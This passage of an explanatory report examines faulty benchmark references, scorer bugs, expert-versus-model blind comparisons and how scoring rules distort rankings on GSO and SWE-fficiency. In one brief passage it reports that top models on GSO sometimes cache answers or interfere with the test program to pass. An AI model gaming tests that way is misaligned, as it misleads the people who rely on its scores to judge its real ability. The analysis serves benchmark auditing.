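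Models can pass some broken tasks. The best model passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro, or about 587 tasks, but the engineers considered only 482 free of known faults, so it passed at least 105 that they called broken. Incomplete tests, which are easier to pass, were the main fault in only about 69 tasks, so it also passed at least 36 whose main fault was something else. It may have guessed the missing requirements, or the human fix may have been in its training data. OpenAI found signs of such exposure in SWE-bench Verified, where GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the model's reasoning referred to a parameter that the task didn't mention but that Django, the project involved, had added in a later release.

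### When the answer and its check share an error

Some benchmarks generate their reference answers with a program that an expert wrote, and anyone can rerun the program to check them. Xiao and Cai's November 2026 audit shows that this check can miss errors in the program itself. In RuleArena Tax, one line of the tax form requires subtracting one amount from another and entering zero if the result is negative, but the program left out the zero rule. In one case it calculated 7,102 − 8,192 = −1,090, added the remaining $703, and produced a refund of $387. With the rule, the taxpayer owes $703.

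Rerunning the program gives −387 again, so the wrong answer passes the check. When Xiao and Cai restored the rule, 27 of the 300 reference answers (9%) changed. The benchmark also contains a separate program that analyses individual rules and applies the zero rule correctly. Comparing the two programs could have exposed the error.

OpenExempt, a benchmark about bankruptcy law, has two reference calculations that contradict each other. In one, a debtor can protect at most $4,450 of an $8,200 car under a particular provision. The other applies the same provision twice and protects the full $8,200. Such conflicts affect 33 of 100 records. Xiao and Cai don't say which amount is legally correct, but at least one must be wrong. The benchmark also gives the lower amounts to models as solved steps in later tasks, so any error in them could spread to the models' answers.

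Two errors can also cancel each other out. In a tax case from DeonticBench, Alice supports her father Bob, and each of them should count for a $2,000 exemption. The reference program counts Bob twice and omits Alice, which still gives the correct total of $4,000. Checking the final answer doesn't reveal the errors, but the program would give wrong answers for other families. DeonticBench offers these programs as training material.

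The audit's largest effect on scores came from how answers were marked, not from the experts' answers. The LegalBench scorer described above also deletes decimal points before it parses a number. In one case, the reference was $259,487, and a model's answer of $259,487.13 became 25,948,713. Correcting the scorer raised the share of accepted answers by more than 80 percentage points for each of three models, with the references and responses unchanged.

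Some errors can be detected without an expert or a rival answer. Labels in PolicyGuardBench record whether an agent's actions broke a policy, and 279 groups of records have identical inputs but different labels. In one version of the test set, 143 of 11,545 records belong to such groups, and any system that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels. Xiao and Cai don't count these as 61 annotator mistakes, because the inputs are summaries and may have lost the details that justified the different labels.

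## Do experts' written answers win when judges compare them with machine answers?

A news summary or a piece of medical advice has no single correct version to mark it against, so the question, as with a speed patch, is whether the expert's version is better than the alternative. It often isn't. In results that OpenAI published in April 2026, professionals' work beat GPT-5.5's in only about 15% of comparisons. Experts still win some tests, and some of their losses came from comparisons that were unfair to them.

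### How a blind comparison works

The usual design applies the paired comparison to texts:

1. Give the expert and the model the same prompt, files and length limit.
2. Remove names and other signs of who wrote each answer.
3. Show both answers to a judge in random order, and ask which is better or whether they tie.
4. Have several judges assess each pair separately.
5. Repeat this for many prompts and calculate the model's win rate.

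With ties counted as half a win, the win rate and its approximate 95% interval are

w = (wins + ties / 2) / comparisons

w ± 1.96 × √(w × (1 − w) / n)

Here n is the number of prompts. Extra judges make the verdict on each pair more reliable, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how the model would do on other prompts. With 100 prompts, the 95% confidence interval is about ±10 points, so a win rate of 55% doesn't establish a preference. Narrowing the interval to ±5 points takes about 380 prompts.

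Some benchmarks instead report "wins or ties", which gives the model full credit for every tie. If 30% of comparisons are ties and the two sides split the rest evenly, the model and the expert each win or tie 65% of the time.

Researchers can also test the judges with pairs in which one answer is known to be worse. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) showed native speakers a human translation and a deliberately damaged copy of it, for example one with a name swapped. The judges preferred the undamaged version 99.8% of the time and called the rest ties.

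### References that lost to machines

Problems with human-written references showed up early in news summarization. The CNN/DailyMail and XSUM datasets contain hundreds of thousands of articles with reference summaries by journalists, who didn't write them for a benchmark. CNN/DailyMail uses the bullet-point highlights from the two news sites, and XSUM uses the bold opening text of BBC articles. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023) paid crowd workers to rate these references alongside summaries by ten language models. One of the best models was Instruct Davinci, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions.

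| Summaries | Faithful to the article, CNN/DailyMail | Faithful to the article, XSUM | Relevance out of 5, CNN/DailyMail | Relevance out of 5, XSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human references | 84% | 37% | 3.94 | 3.00 |
| Instruct Davinci | 99% | 97% | 4.60 | 4.28 |

XSUM normally removes the bold text from the article, so any fact that appeared only there would look made up. The 37% therefore doesn't mean that BBC journalists invented facts.

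Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues responded by commissioning better references. Six freelance writers summarised articles in about 50 words each, for $4 an article. Six judges then compared 100 of these summaries with Instruct Davinci summaries of almost the same length, without knowing which was which. As a group, the judges had no preference, and they agreed with one another barely more than they would by chance. One judge, who had also written summaries for the study, chose the machine's version 57% of the time, but with 100 pairs that is too close to 50% to mean much.

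Translation references lost their lead later. WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems, has annotators mark the errors in each system's output and treats the human reference as one more system. Kim and colleagues collected the reference's rank in each language pair:

| Year | Language pair | Rank of the human reference |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | English–German (two references) | 1st and 3rd of 16 |
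| 2022 | English–Russian | 1st of 16 |
| 2022 | English–Chinese | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | English–German | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Hebrew–English | 1st of 13 |
| 2023 | Chinese–English | 12th of 16 |
| 2024 | English–German (two references) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| 2024 | English–Spanish | 8th of 15 |
| 2024 | Japanese–Chinese | 2nd of 15 |

Of the three references in 2023, only the Chinese–English one failed to rank first. Annotators found at least one error in 87% of its segments, but they also found errors in 86% of the segments of the 2022 English–Chinese reference, which did rank first. The share of segments with errors therefore doesn't show on its own whether a reference beats the machine translations. By 2024 no reference ranked first, but the systems had improved, so the translators hadn't necessarily got worse.

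The organisers of WMT's 2023 task on automatic scoring acknowledged the problem in their paper's title, "Metrics might be guilty but references are not innocent", as cited in *Quality and Quantity of Machine Translation References for Automatic Metrics* (2024). Translation researchers have since made more use of scoring programs that read only the source text and the translation. They have also built test sets such as WMT24++, whose references are translations that people have corrected.

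### Physicians' answers

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, contains 5,000 realistic health conversations. Physicians listed what a good reply to each one should include or avoid, about 48,000 criteria in all. GPT-4.1 grades each reply against the criteria for that conversation instead of choosing between two answers.

Physicians also wrote replies, some from scratch and some by editing a model's draft. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that unaided physicians scored lowest, but physicians could improve drafts by models from September 2024. By April 2025, unedited answers from the models o3 and GPT-4.1 outscored the physicians. The National Law Review's *HealthBench* also reports that physicians could improve the older models' answers.

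The experiment with drafts suggests that the physicians left out things they knew when they wrote replies unaided. If they could add something useful to a draft that already outscored their own replies, lack of knowledge can't fully explain their low scores. Writing a long, complete chat reply from scratch is a different skill from knowing medicine, and doctors seldom need it.

HealthBench Professional, released in April 2026, gave the physicians better conditions. It has 525 cases based on the questions that clinicians ask. The physicians answered tasks in their own specialty with unlimited time and web access, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Clinicians*. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* gives these scores:

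| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 in ChatGPT for Clinicians | 59.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |
| Physicians | 43.7 |
| Grok 4.2 | 36.1 |

If the gap between a model and the physicians varied from case to case with a standard deviation of 40 points, the average gap over 525 cases would have a margin of error of about ±3.4 points. GPT-5.4's lead of 4.4 points would be slightly larger than that margin, and the lead of the clinicians' version would be much larger. OpenAI built the benchmark and tested its own models on it, which is a reason for caution. But about a third of the cases came from doctors who were trying to expose models' weaknesses, which should have favoured the physicians.

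Newer models have extended the lead. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports scores of 63.4 for that model and 60.9 for Claude Fable 5. It reports no new physician score, so comparing these figures with the earlier 43.7 assumes that the marking hasn't changed. That assumption matters because one system's score on part of the benchmark fell by 6.4 points when *MeditronFO* (2026) replaced HealthBench's grader with another model. The new grader agreed with physicians' marks slightly better than the physicians agreed with one another, so neither grader is obviously wrong.

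OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports that a panel of physicians reviewed 3,500 responses and rated GPT-5.5 Instant's above those written by other physicians, who had unlimited time and internet access but no AI. The announcement doesn't say whether the panel knew who had written each response, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison known to be blind.

Physicians did better when they could talk to the patient. *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026) scored primary care physicians and an AI "co-clinician" on how they handled medical scenarios. The physicians led in five of six areas, including history taking (93 to 80) and spotting warning signs (87 to 67), and tied on triage at 92.

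### Professionals' work products

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) is closest to the design described above. Professionals from 44 occupations, with an average of 14 years' experience, turned their own work into tasks. A task might ask for a spreadsheet, a legal document or a slide deck, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Other professionals from the same occupation then compared unlabelled human and machine versions, usually spending more than an hour on each comparison.

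On the 220 public tasks, Claude Opus 4.1, the best model at the time, won or tied 47.6% of comparisons. The team collected nine comparisons per task for each model, with three judges for each of three versions of the model's work. The margin of error is between ±2.2 points, if all nine comparisons were independent, and ±6.6 points, if the nine always agreed.

Judges agreed with one another 71% of the time. When new judges reviewed a set of tasks that GPT-5 had lost, they favoured GPT-5 in 23% of their ratings. They called its work bad or worse in about 29%, and usable but weaker than the expert's in roughly half.

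By April 2026 the results were very different. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 won or tied 84.9% of its comparisons with experts' answers, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3%. The expert won only 15.1% of comparisons with GPT-5.5, so the two could have won equally often only if almost 70% of the comparisons were ties. Epoch AI notes that GDPval's public leaderboard also reports wins without ties, which is the better figure for checking which side won more often.

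### Why might the machine's answer win?

A machine can win a blind comparison without having written the better answer. Changing one part of the experiment at a time separates the explanations:

| Possible explanation | Change to the experiment | Result if the explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Judges reward length | Hold both answers to the same length | The machine's lead shrinks |
| Judges reward polish | Show both answers as plain text in one layout | The machine's lead shrinks |
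| The expert had too little time or pay | Pay other experts to spend longer | The new answers do better against the same machine answers |
| The expert had a different brief | Give both the same instructions | The machine's lead shrinks |
| The machine's answer is better | Make all these changes and check the facts separately | The lead remains |

Much of the early failure in news summaries probably came from using highlights, which were written for a different purpose. Highlights are meant to sit beside an article and attract readers, and they lost badly to machine summaries. Summaries by freelancers who were instructed to summarise did about as well as the machine ones. But these also differed from the highlights in length and author, so the study doesn't show how much each change contributed. Medical replies have a similar problem. *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark built from Chinese online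 consultations, notes that the platform strictly limits the length of doctors' messages. It therefore uses the doctor's reply only to draft a list of criteria, including length limits, which physicians then revise.

In GDPval, the prompt should favour the expert, who wrote the task and knew its background. When Patwardhan and colleagues cut the prompts to 42% of their length by removing context, GPT-5 did worse. Lack of effort is also an unlikely explanation in GDPval, since the human versions came from professionals' real work. It's harder to rule out for the physicians, because being allowed unlimited time doesn't mean they took much.

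Length matters most when judges mark answers against criteria, because a longer answer has more chances to meet each one. HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length, according to *InclusionMed* (2026), and the newest models' scores of over 60 include that adjustment.

The evidence on whether polish sways judges is mixed. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of GDPval comparisons when the work was plain text, against 46% for PDFs and 48% for slides. A preference for attractive layout could explain the gap, but plain-text tasks also tend to come from different occupations, which could explain it too. In another experiment, GPT-5's win rate rose by five points with a prompt that mainly told it to check its formatting. The prompt also asked for other checks, so formatting alone may account for less than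 five points.

Random assignment would give a clearer answer. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) randomly assigned physicians to see either the text alone or the text with its citations. The study compared AI systems only with each other, but the same method would work for comparisons with experts. However, the physicians took a median of 127 seconds per rating, which left little time to check facts.

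Blinding can also fail. Patwardhan and colleagues warn that judges could have recognised some models by their style, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Replacing human judges with a model doesn't remove a shared bias towards length or polish. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) had a small Gemini model judge GDPval work with authors hidden and answer positions balanced. It found that three judge models agreed on 72% to 77% of pairs, though a shared bias could produce that agreement.

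GPT-5.5's lead on GDPval is so large that it probably comes mainly from better work. Polished presentation may explain part of the lead, but nobody has published a test that measures how much.

### What a weak reference does to automatic scores

Human judges are expensive, so many benchmarks score a text by its similarity to the reference. A simple version counts shared words:

score = 2 × shared words / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

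Suppose a council is closing the Mill Lane bridge for six weeks from 3 May. A weak reference is "Council says bridge will close for two months", which gives the wrong duration. A better one is "Mill Lane bridge will close for six weeks from 3 May".

| Answer | Score against the weak reference | Score against the better reference |
|---|---|---|
| "Mill Lane bridge shuts for six weeks from 3 May" (correct) | 0.22 | 0.86 |
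| "The bridge will close for two months" (wrong) | 0.80 | 0.44 |

With the weak reference, the wrong answer wins easily because it repeats the reference's mistake. Only a copy of the reference scores 1.00, so even a perfect answer loses points. Similarity scoring against a weak reference therefore makes the best answers look worse, whereas a weak reference patch in a speed benchmark makes models look better than they are.

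Real scoring programs behave the same way. Kim and colleagues kept each translation fixed and added a neighbouring passage from the same document to its reference. The extra text was on the same topic, but nothing in the source passage supported it. The average chrF score, which measures shared character sequences on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 13 points. Four more sophisticated programs also gave lower scores.

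In the news study, systems that scored higher on ROUGE-L, another measure of shared wording, tended to be less faithful to XSUM's articles. When Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues used the freelancers' summaries as references instead, higher-scoring systems clearly tended to be more faithful. On CNN/DailyMail, older models trained on the dataset's own references still scored higher on ROUGE-L than Instruct Davinci, which human raters preferred.

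## What do failed references do to scores, rankings and claims of progress?

A failed reference can raise or lower a model's score. If an expert's patch is no faster than the code it replaced, a model can match it by leaving the code unchanged. If an expert's answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly loses the point. Public results from GSO and SWE-fficiency make it possible to check these effects. In both benchmarks, failed references are too rare to explain much of models' progress, and the rules for combining tasks into one score have probably changed the rankings more.

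### What unchanged code scores on GSO

A GSO task usually has several tests. Shetty and colleagues combine them with a harmonic mean, so that a large gain on one test can't hide a slowdown on another:

S = n / sum of [T(model) / T(reference)] over the n tests

A patch succeeds if it is correct and S is at least 0.95.

If a model leaves the code unchanged, its runtime is the baseline's, so each term in the sum is the reference's speedup on that test. This gives

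S for unchanged code = 1 / average of the reference's speedups

Unchanged code therefore succeeds whenever that average is no more than 1/0.95, or about 1.053. These are some invented references for a task with two tests:

| Reference's speedups | Average | S for unchanged code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 and 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | Success |
| 1.00 and 1.08 | 1.04 | 0.96 | Success |
| 0.80 and 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.95 | Success |
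| 1.00 and 1.20 | 1.10 | 0.91 | Failure |
| 1.00 and 2.00 | 1.50 | 0.67 | Failure |

Unchanged code usually fails if the reference is clearly faster on one test, but a slowdown on the other test can cancel out that gain, as with the speedups of 0.80 and 1.30.

The published rule doesn't require a patch to beat the baseline. Adding that condition would stop unchanged code from passing, but if the reference is no faster than the baseline, a patch that saved 0.1% of the runtime would still count as expert-level work.

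Lower pass marks make weak references a bigger problem, and readers can change the pass mark on the GSO leaderboard. At a pass mark of 0.80, unchanged code passes against any reference with an average speedup of 1.25 or less, including references that barely met GSO's usual entry requirement of 1.2.

At the standard mark, few tasks seem to be at risk. In the replays, 11 of GSO's 102 references did not beat the baseline every time, and four of those gave no usable result. That leaves seven tasks that seem to be at risk, plus any whose reference makes a real but tiny gain.

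Early scores suggest that the number of free successes was even lower. In 2025, Claude 4.0 wrote correct patches for 70% of the tasks but succeeded on fewer than 5%. If unchanged code had passed on seven tasks, Claude should have succeeded on about five of them, which would be its entire score. This assumes that its patches for those seven tasks were as likely to be correct as its other patches and didn't slow the code down.

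### What unchanged code scores on SWE-fficiency

Ma and colleagues also use a harmonic mean, but they apply it to the Speedup Ratios (SR) of all 498 tasks:

score = 498 / sum of [1 / max(SR, 0.001)]

The floor of 0.001 limits the damage from any one task. An empty patch, or one that breaks the tests, gets the ratio that unchanged code would get, which is 1 divided by the reference's speedup:

| Reference's speedup | SR for an empty or broken patch | Amount added to the sum |
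|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 1.38 | 0.72 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 |
| 1,000 or more | 0.001 | 1,000 |

A lower sum means a higher score. With a sound reference, breaking the tests lowers the model's score. But if the reference slows the code to 0.90 times its original speed, a broken patch gets 1.11 and appears to beat the expert. A correct patch with a speedup of 0.95 gets 0.95/0.90, or 1.06, which is lower than the broken patch's score.

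This flaw has little effect on the published scores, because a failed reference adds only about 1 to the sum. Claude Opus 4.5 has the best published score, 0.225, which implies a sum of about 2,213. In the replays, 28 of SWE-fficiency's references did not beat the baseline every time. If Opus 4.5 scored about 1 on each of those tasks, they contributed just over 1% of its sum. Removing them would lower its score to 0.215, and other models' scores would fall by a similar proportion.

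Failed references will matter more as models improve. If a model matched the expert on every task, its sum would be 498, and those same 28 tasks would make up 5.6% of it.

### When a formula divides by the expert's gain

The NanoGPT speedrun benchmark instead divides the time a model saves by the time the expert saves. As the expert's saving approaches zero, a small timing error can change this score enormously. Suppose the baseline takes 100 milliseconds, the model saves half as much time as the expert, and the measured time for the reference could be wrong by 1 millisecond in either direction:

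| Reference (ms) | Model (ms) | Fraction recovered | Range | Speedup Ratio | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 75 | 0.50 | 0.49 to 0.51 | 0.667 | 0.653 to 0.680 |
| 95 | 97.5 | 0.50 | 0.42 to 0.63 | 0.974 | 0.964 to 0.985 |
| 99 | 99.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 to infinity | 0.995 | 0.985 to 1.005 |

If the reference is slower than the baseline, the score's sign is reversed. With a reference time of 102 milliseconds, a model that cuts the runtime to 90 milliseconds scores −5, and one that raises it to 110 milliseconds scores +5.

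The Speedup Ratio stays steady when the expert saves only 1 millisecond, but unchanged code would score 0.99, almost the same as a model that recovered half the gain would score. A benchmark that uses the ratio therefore needs a separate check that each reference still beats its baseline.

### Low scores with perfect references

A harmonic mean can give a misleading score even when every reference is sound. If a model matches the expert on 497 tasks and falls to the floor on one, its score is

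498 / (497 + 1,000) = 0.33

Someone who read this as "a third of expert performance" would badly misjudge the model.

Something similar happens with real submissions. Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the sum came from the worst tasks of each of eight submissions:

| Tasks | Share of the sum |
|---|---|
| Worst one | 6.3% to 33.6% |
| Worst five | 31.4% to 73.1% |
| Worst ten | 58.5% to 82.8% |

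Ten tasks, 2% of the benchmark, account for most of every score. Claude Opus 4.5 had a Speedup Ratio of 0.00134 on one task, which added about 746 to the sum of reciprocals in its harmonic mean. Without that task, its score would rise from 0.225 to 0.34.

Failed references can't explain ratios this low. An empty or broken patch gets a ratio of 1 divided by the expert's speedup, so it comes close to the floor only when the expert made the code hundreds of times as fast. The tasks that dominate the score therefore probably have exceptionally good references, unless the model's own patch caused an extreme slowdown.

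A reference that is too fast because it is wrong could still distort this score far more than one that gives no speedup. If an expert patch reached a speedup of 500 by skipping necessary work, a correct patch that only doubled the speed would get a ratio of 0.004 and add 250 to the sum. A reference with no gain adds about 1.

Chen and colleagues tested a gentler penalty by raising the floor from 0.001 to 0.5, so that no task could add more than 2. Six of the eight submissions changed rank, and 8 of the 28 possible pairs changed order. The table shows the results with the same models' successes on GSO:

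| Model | GSO successes (of 102) | SWE-fficiency, official score | SWE-fficiency, floor of 0.5 | SWE-fficiency tasks faster than the expert (of 498) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42 | 0.155 | 0.952 | 258 |
| GPT-5.2 | 28 | 0.148 | 0.944 | 259 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 0.225 | 0.904 | 212 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19 | 0.102 | 0.888 | 235 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 15 | 0.116 | 0.767 | 164 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 0.106 | 0.818 | 185 |
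| GPT-5 | 7 | 0.157 | 0.867 | 228 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4 | 0.031 | 0.613 | 38 |

A floor of 0.5 is probably too lenient, and it isn't proposed as the right one. The typical expert patch more than doubles the speed, so unchanged code would score the floor value on at least half the tasks and between 0.5 and about 0.67 overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score of 0.613 is within that range, so the model may do no better than leaving the code unchanged.

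A strong penalty for severe failures can also make sense. A company that plans to merge patches automatically may care more about the ten worst results than about the typical one. But it should read the official score as a measure of those failures, not of average speed.

### Why the two leaderboards disagree

The official GSO and SWE-fficiency rankings order 9 of the 28 pairs of models differently. GPT-5's rank changes most, from seventh on GSO to second on SWE-fficiency.

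To find out how much of this came from the scoring rules, Chen and colleagues kept the submissions' results and changed only the way they combined them. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for exactly opposite ones:

| Scoring | Correlation between the rankings | Pairs in a different order |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's official rule | 0.452 | 9 of 28 |
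| GSO's rule for both | 0.762 | 6 of 28 |
| SWE-fficiency's rule for both | 0.238 | 11 of 28 |

Using GSO's rule for both benchmarks removes a third of the disagreements between their rankings. Raising SWE-fficiency's floor to 0.5 removes more. The two rankings then order only three pairs differently, all among GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The heavy penalty for a few tasks therefore seems to cause most of the disagreement. However, the correlations are imprecise with only eight submissions, and some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks contain different tasks.

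Timing noise is a less likely cause. Ma and colleagues timed the same patches three times, and each system's overall score varied by less than 1%. They conclude that differences in rank reflect real differences in ability. But they didn't have the models attempt the tasks again or try other scoring rules, so the test supports only the conclusion that timing noise has little effect on overall scores.

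Precise timing did not keep the ranking of models stable in their own paper. In the repeated timings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.048, GPT-5 mini 0.021 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 0.008. The main results table has the same three models in the opposite order, at 0.024, 0.039 and 0.041. The two tables may come from different attempts or different versions of the scoring rule.

### When a ranking survives bad references

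If a benchmark counts successes and k of its tasks have bad references, those tasks can account for at most k successes of any lead. A model that leads another by more than k would therefore stay ahead without them.

For GSO, k is 11 if every reference that wasn't faster in all the replays counts as bad, including the four without usable results. Claude Opus 4.6 leads GPT-5.2 by 14 successes, so it would stay ahead whatever happened on those tasks. The same is true of the leader in 17 of the 28 pairs. The other 11 pairs have gaps of 11 or fewer, so their order could change. This worst case assumes that the leader passed every bad task and its rival passed none.

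The usual effect should be much smaller. If every model passes the bad tasks, they all gain the same number of points and their order stays the same. Noise is a greater risk. Suppose a coin flip decides each model's result on each of seven tasks. The difference between two models on those tasks would then have a standard deviation of about 1.9 successes. Noise of that size could easily reverse GPT-5.2's lead of one success over Claude Opus 4.5, but is very unlikely to reverse a lead of ten.

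Bad references can also favour models that rarely break code. When a task's target is weak, any correct patch that doesn't slow the code will pass, so the result depends mainly on whether the model breaks something. Ma and colleagues found that 40% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's patches failed the tests, compared with 9% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Under a rule like GSO's, Opus 4.5 would gain more from weak targets, even if neither model could match a real expert improvement.

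Wrong answer keys have a similar effect when one model happens to make the same mistake as the key or use the same convention. After researchers corrected SciCode, for example, GPT-5.6 Sol rose from third to first in steps solved among the five models in the earlier table.

A single broken patch could also reverse close rankings on SWE-fficiency, however good the references are. GPT-5's score of 0.157 and Claude Opus 4.6's 0.155 correspond to sums of about 3,170 and 3,207. One broken patch on a task where the expert's speedup was 40 would add more than that difference of 37 to a model's sum.

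### Which way do errors push claims of progress?

Weak targets and wrong answer keys distort progress at different stages. Suppose 10% of a benchmark's tasks are faulty. Every model passes the tasks with weak targets, and no model passes the ones with wrong keys:

| Success rate on sound tasks | Score if 10% of targets are weak | Score if 10% of keys are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14.5% | 4.5% |
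| 50% | 55% | 45% |
| 90% | 91% | 81% |
| 95% | 95.5% | 85.5% |
| 100% | 100% | 90% |

Weak targets exaggerate ability most when models are bad at the task. They don't necessarily exaggerate progress, because older models get the free points too. If 10% of tasks give every model free points, an improvement from 5% to 50% on the sound tasks appears as an improvement from 14.5% to 55% overall. The measured gain is then 40.5 points instead of 45, and less than fourfold instead of tenfold.

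Wrong keys distort the scores of the strongest models most. Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong and models fail those questions. A model that improves from 90% to 95% on the other questions has halved its failure rate there, but its measured failure rate falls only from 19% to 14.5%. Even a perfect model would score 90%, and researchers could mistake that ceiling for a limit on what models can do. SciCode scores on whole problems rose by more than 50 points after correction, which shows how much ability a faulty key can hide.

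A model can score above the share of sound questions by reproducing the answer key's errors. Such a score is a reason to check whether the model has seen the key, though it may also have guessed what the question's author intended.

The direction of the error can also depend on when the benchmark measures its reference. Suppose an expert patch has no real effect, but lucky timings gave it a recorded speedup of 1.25. A model then makes the code 1.10 times as fast. If the benchmark keeps using the recorded speedup, the model's ratio is 1.10/1.25, or 0.88, so it seems to fall short of the expert despite its real gain. If the benchmark times the reference again and finds no speedup, the ratio is 1.10 and the model beats the expert, but even unchanged code would match the expert.

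SWE-Perf is the benchmark most exposed to failed references. Its published expert patches have an average minimum gain of 10.9%, but when Chen and colleagues replayed them, 101 of the 138 tasks with usable results had a typical change within five percentage points of zero. Comparing models with the published 10.9% probably makes them look worse than they are. SWE-Perf had no comparable public submissions, so nobody has measured the effect on a real ranking.

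If a lab compares a new model's score on a corrected benchmark with an old model's score on the original version, any gain from the corrections will look like progress. The lab needs to score both models on the same version, especially for a benchmark like FrontierMath, where reviewers corrected or removed 42% of the problems.

### Is the progress on GSO real?

The best models on GSO have improved far more than failed references could explain. In May 2025, every model that Shetty and colleagues tested succeeded on fewer than 5% of the tasks. In a later set of their results, Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44.1%, ahead of Claude Opus 4.6 at high effort with 42.4% and GPT-5.5 with 40.2%. These figures leave out tasks with missing results, so some are slightly higher than the official scores. The later results include no models newer than spring 2026, and current ones may do better.

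Opus 4.7's score corresponds to 45 successes, while the best model in the May 2025 tests had at most five. Even if all 11 doubtful references had given Opus 4.7 an unearned success and given the earlier model none, Opus 4.7 would still have 34. Failed references therefore account for at most 11 of the roughly 40 additional successes, and probably far fewer.

Even when the reference is sound, some successes may come from cheating, because a model can beat a real expert patch without making the software faster for its users. According to the GSO leaderboard, top models sometimes store answers for reuse or interfere with the test program. The leaderboard now has a second column of scores that penalises such patches, and this column is better for claims about ability.

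The agent software around a model also affects its score. *PerfAgent* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a workflow that shows the model where the program spends its time, tests each patch and prompts the model to keep improving it. With this workflow, GPT-5.1 matched the expert on 39.2% of GSO tasks, compared with 19.6% in OpenHands, a widely used agent. On SWE-fficiency-Lite, a sample of 100 SWE-fficiency tasks, the rate rose from 26% to 74%. The model and the references were the same, so a rising score can reflect better agent software as well as a better model.

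Claims of "human parity" also need careful reading. The GSO (2025) winter update used that phrase for what GSO measures and reported that Claude Opus 4.5 was the first model to reach 25%. A patch succeeds if it comes within 5% of the speed of one developer's commit. That developer may have had other aims and little reason to look for the fastest solution. Matching the commit is a real achievement if the commit improved the code, but it is a weaker result than matching the best an expert could do.

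SWE-fficiency's headline result is misleading in the opposite direction. Ma and colleagues report that leading agents achieve less than 0.23 times the expert speedup, yet GPT-5.2 beat the expert on 259 of 498 tasks (52%). Even if all 28 tasks with doubtful references were among those wins, it would still have won 231 of the other 470 (49%). GPT-5.2's official score for the same patches is 0.148, mostly because of a few severe failures, which count the same as any other loss in the win rate.

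### What the best of ten submissions shows

On the 450 replay-valid tasks from GSO and SWE-fficiency, Chen and colleagues looked for the best result among ten public submissions:

| Benchmark | Replay-valid tasks | At least one submission matched or beat the expert |
|---|---|---|
| GSO | 39 | 30 (77%) |
| SWE-fficiency | 411 | 354 (86%) |
| Total | 450 | 384 (85%) |

At least one correct submission beat the baseline on 449 of the 450. Failed references can't explain these wins, because every expert patch in this set met its benchmark's rule in all 12 replays. This is strong evidence that agents can reach most of these targets.

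At least one of ten agents may match the expert on most tasks even if no single agent does so reliably. If each agent matched the expert on 17% of tasks, and their successes were independent, at least one would succeed on about 1 − 0.83^10, or 84%, of the tasks. Real agents tend to succeed on the same easy tasks, so they would need higher individual rates to reach 84% together. GPT-5.2 alone beat the expert on 52% of all SWE-fficiency tasks.

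Repeated attempts by one model have the same effect. In Shetty and colleagues' 2025 experiments, o4-mini and Claude 3.5 each succeeded on fewer than 4% of GSO tasks when given one attempt, but on more than 12% when the best of eight attempts counted.

Choosing the best of ten patches also favours lucky timings. Suppose all ten patches for a task are truly 5% slower than the reference, and each measured ratio has an error with a standard deviation of three percentage points. The chance that at least one appears to match the reference is about 39%. Timing the winning patch again would remove most of this bias.

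A company could run ten agents and keep the fastest correct patch, but it would have to pay for all ten and have tests good enough to reject the broken ones. The best-of-ten result estimates what such a system might achieve if it always chose correctly. Deng and colleagues found a cheaper workflow that beat the best of five ordinary attempts, even though that best attempt was chosen with perfect knowledge of the results.

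The difference between one attempt and ten is especially clear on the 66 tasks where no submission matched the expert. On 65 of them, at least one of the ten patches beat the baseline. But of the 660 individual attempts, 160 failed the tests or other checks, 3 did not finish and 46 were correct but did not make the code faster, so almost a third produced no valid speedup.

On most of these tasks, the best patch came close to the expert's speed, typically reaching 85% of it on GSO and 88% on SWE-fficiency. On 27 of the 57 SWE-fficiency tasks, it reached between 90% and 100%, so some of these patches would have passed GSO's 95% threshold. On nine others, it reached less than half the expert's speed. Those nine leave the most room for further progress, but they are too few to rank strong models reliably.

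## How can a benchmark's references be checked before release?

Benchmark builders can catch most failed references before release by treating each one like any other submission and trying to show that it doesn't work. The cheap checks come first, since there is no point in timing a reference that gives wrong answers:

1. Rebuild the task on a clean machine and run the reference.
2. Check its answers with tests that played no part in selecting it.
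3. Score the baseline, an empty submission and some deliberately bad ones, and confirm that each gets the result it should.
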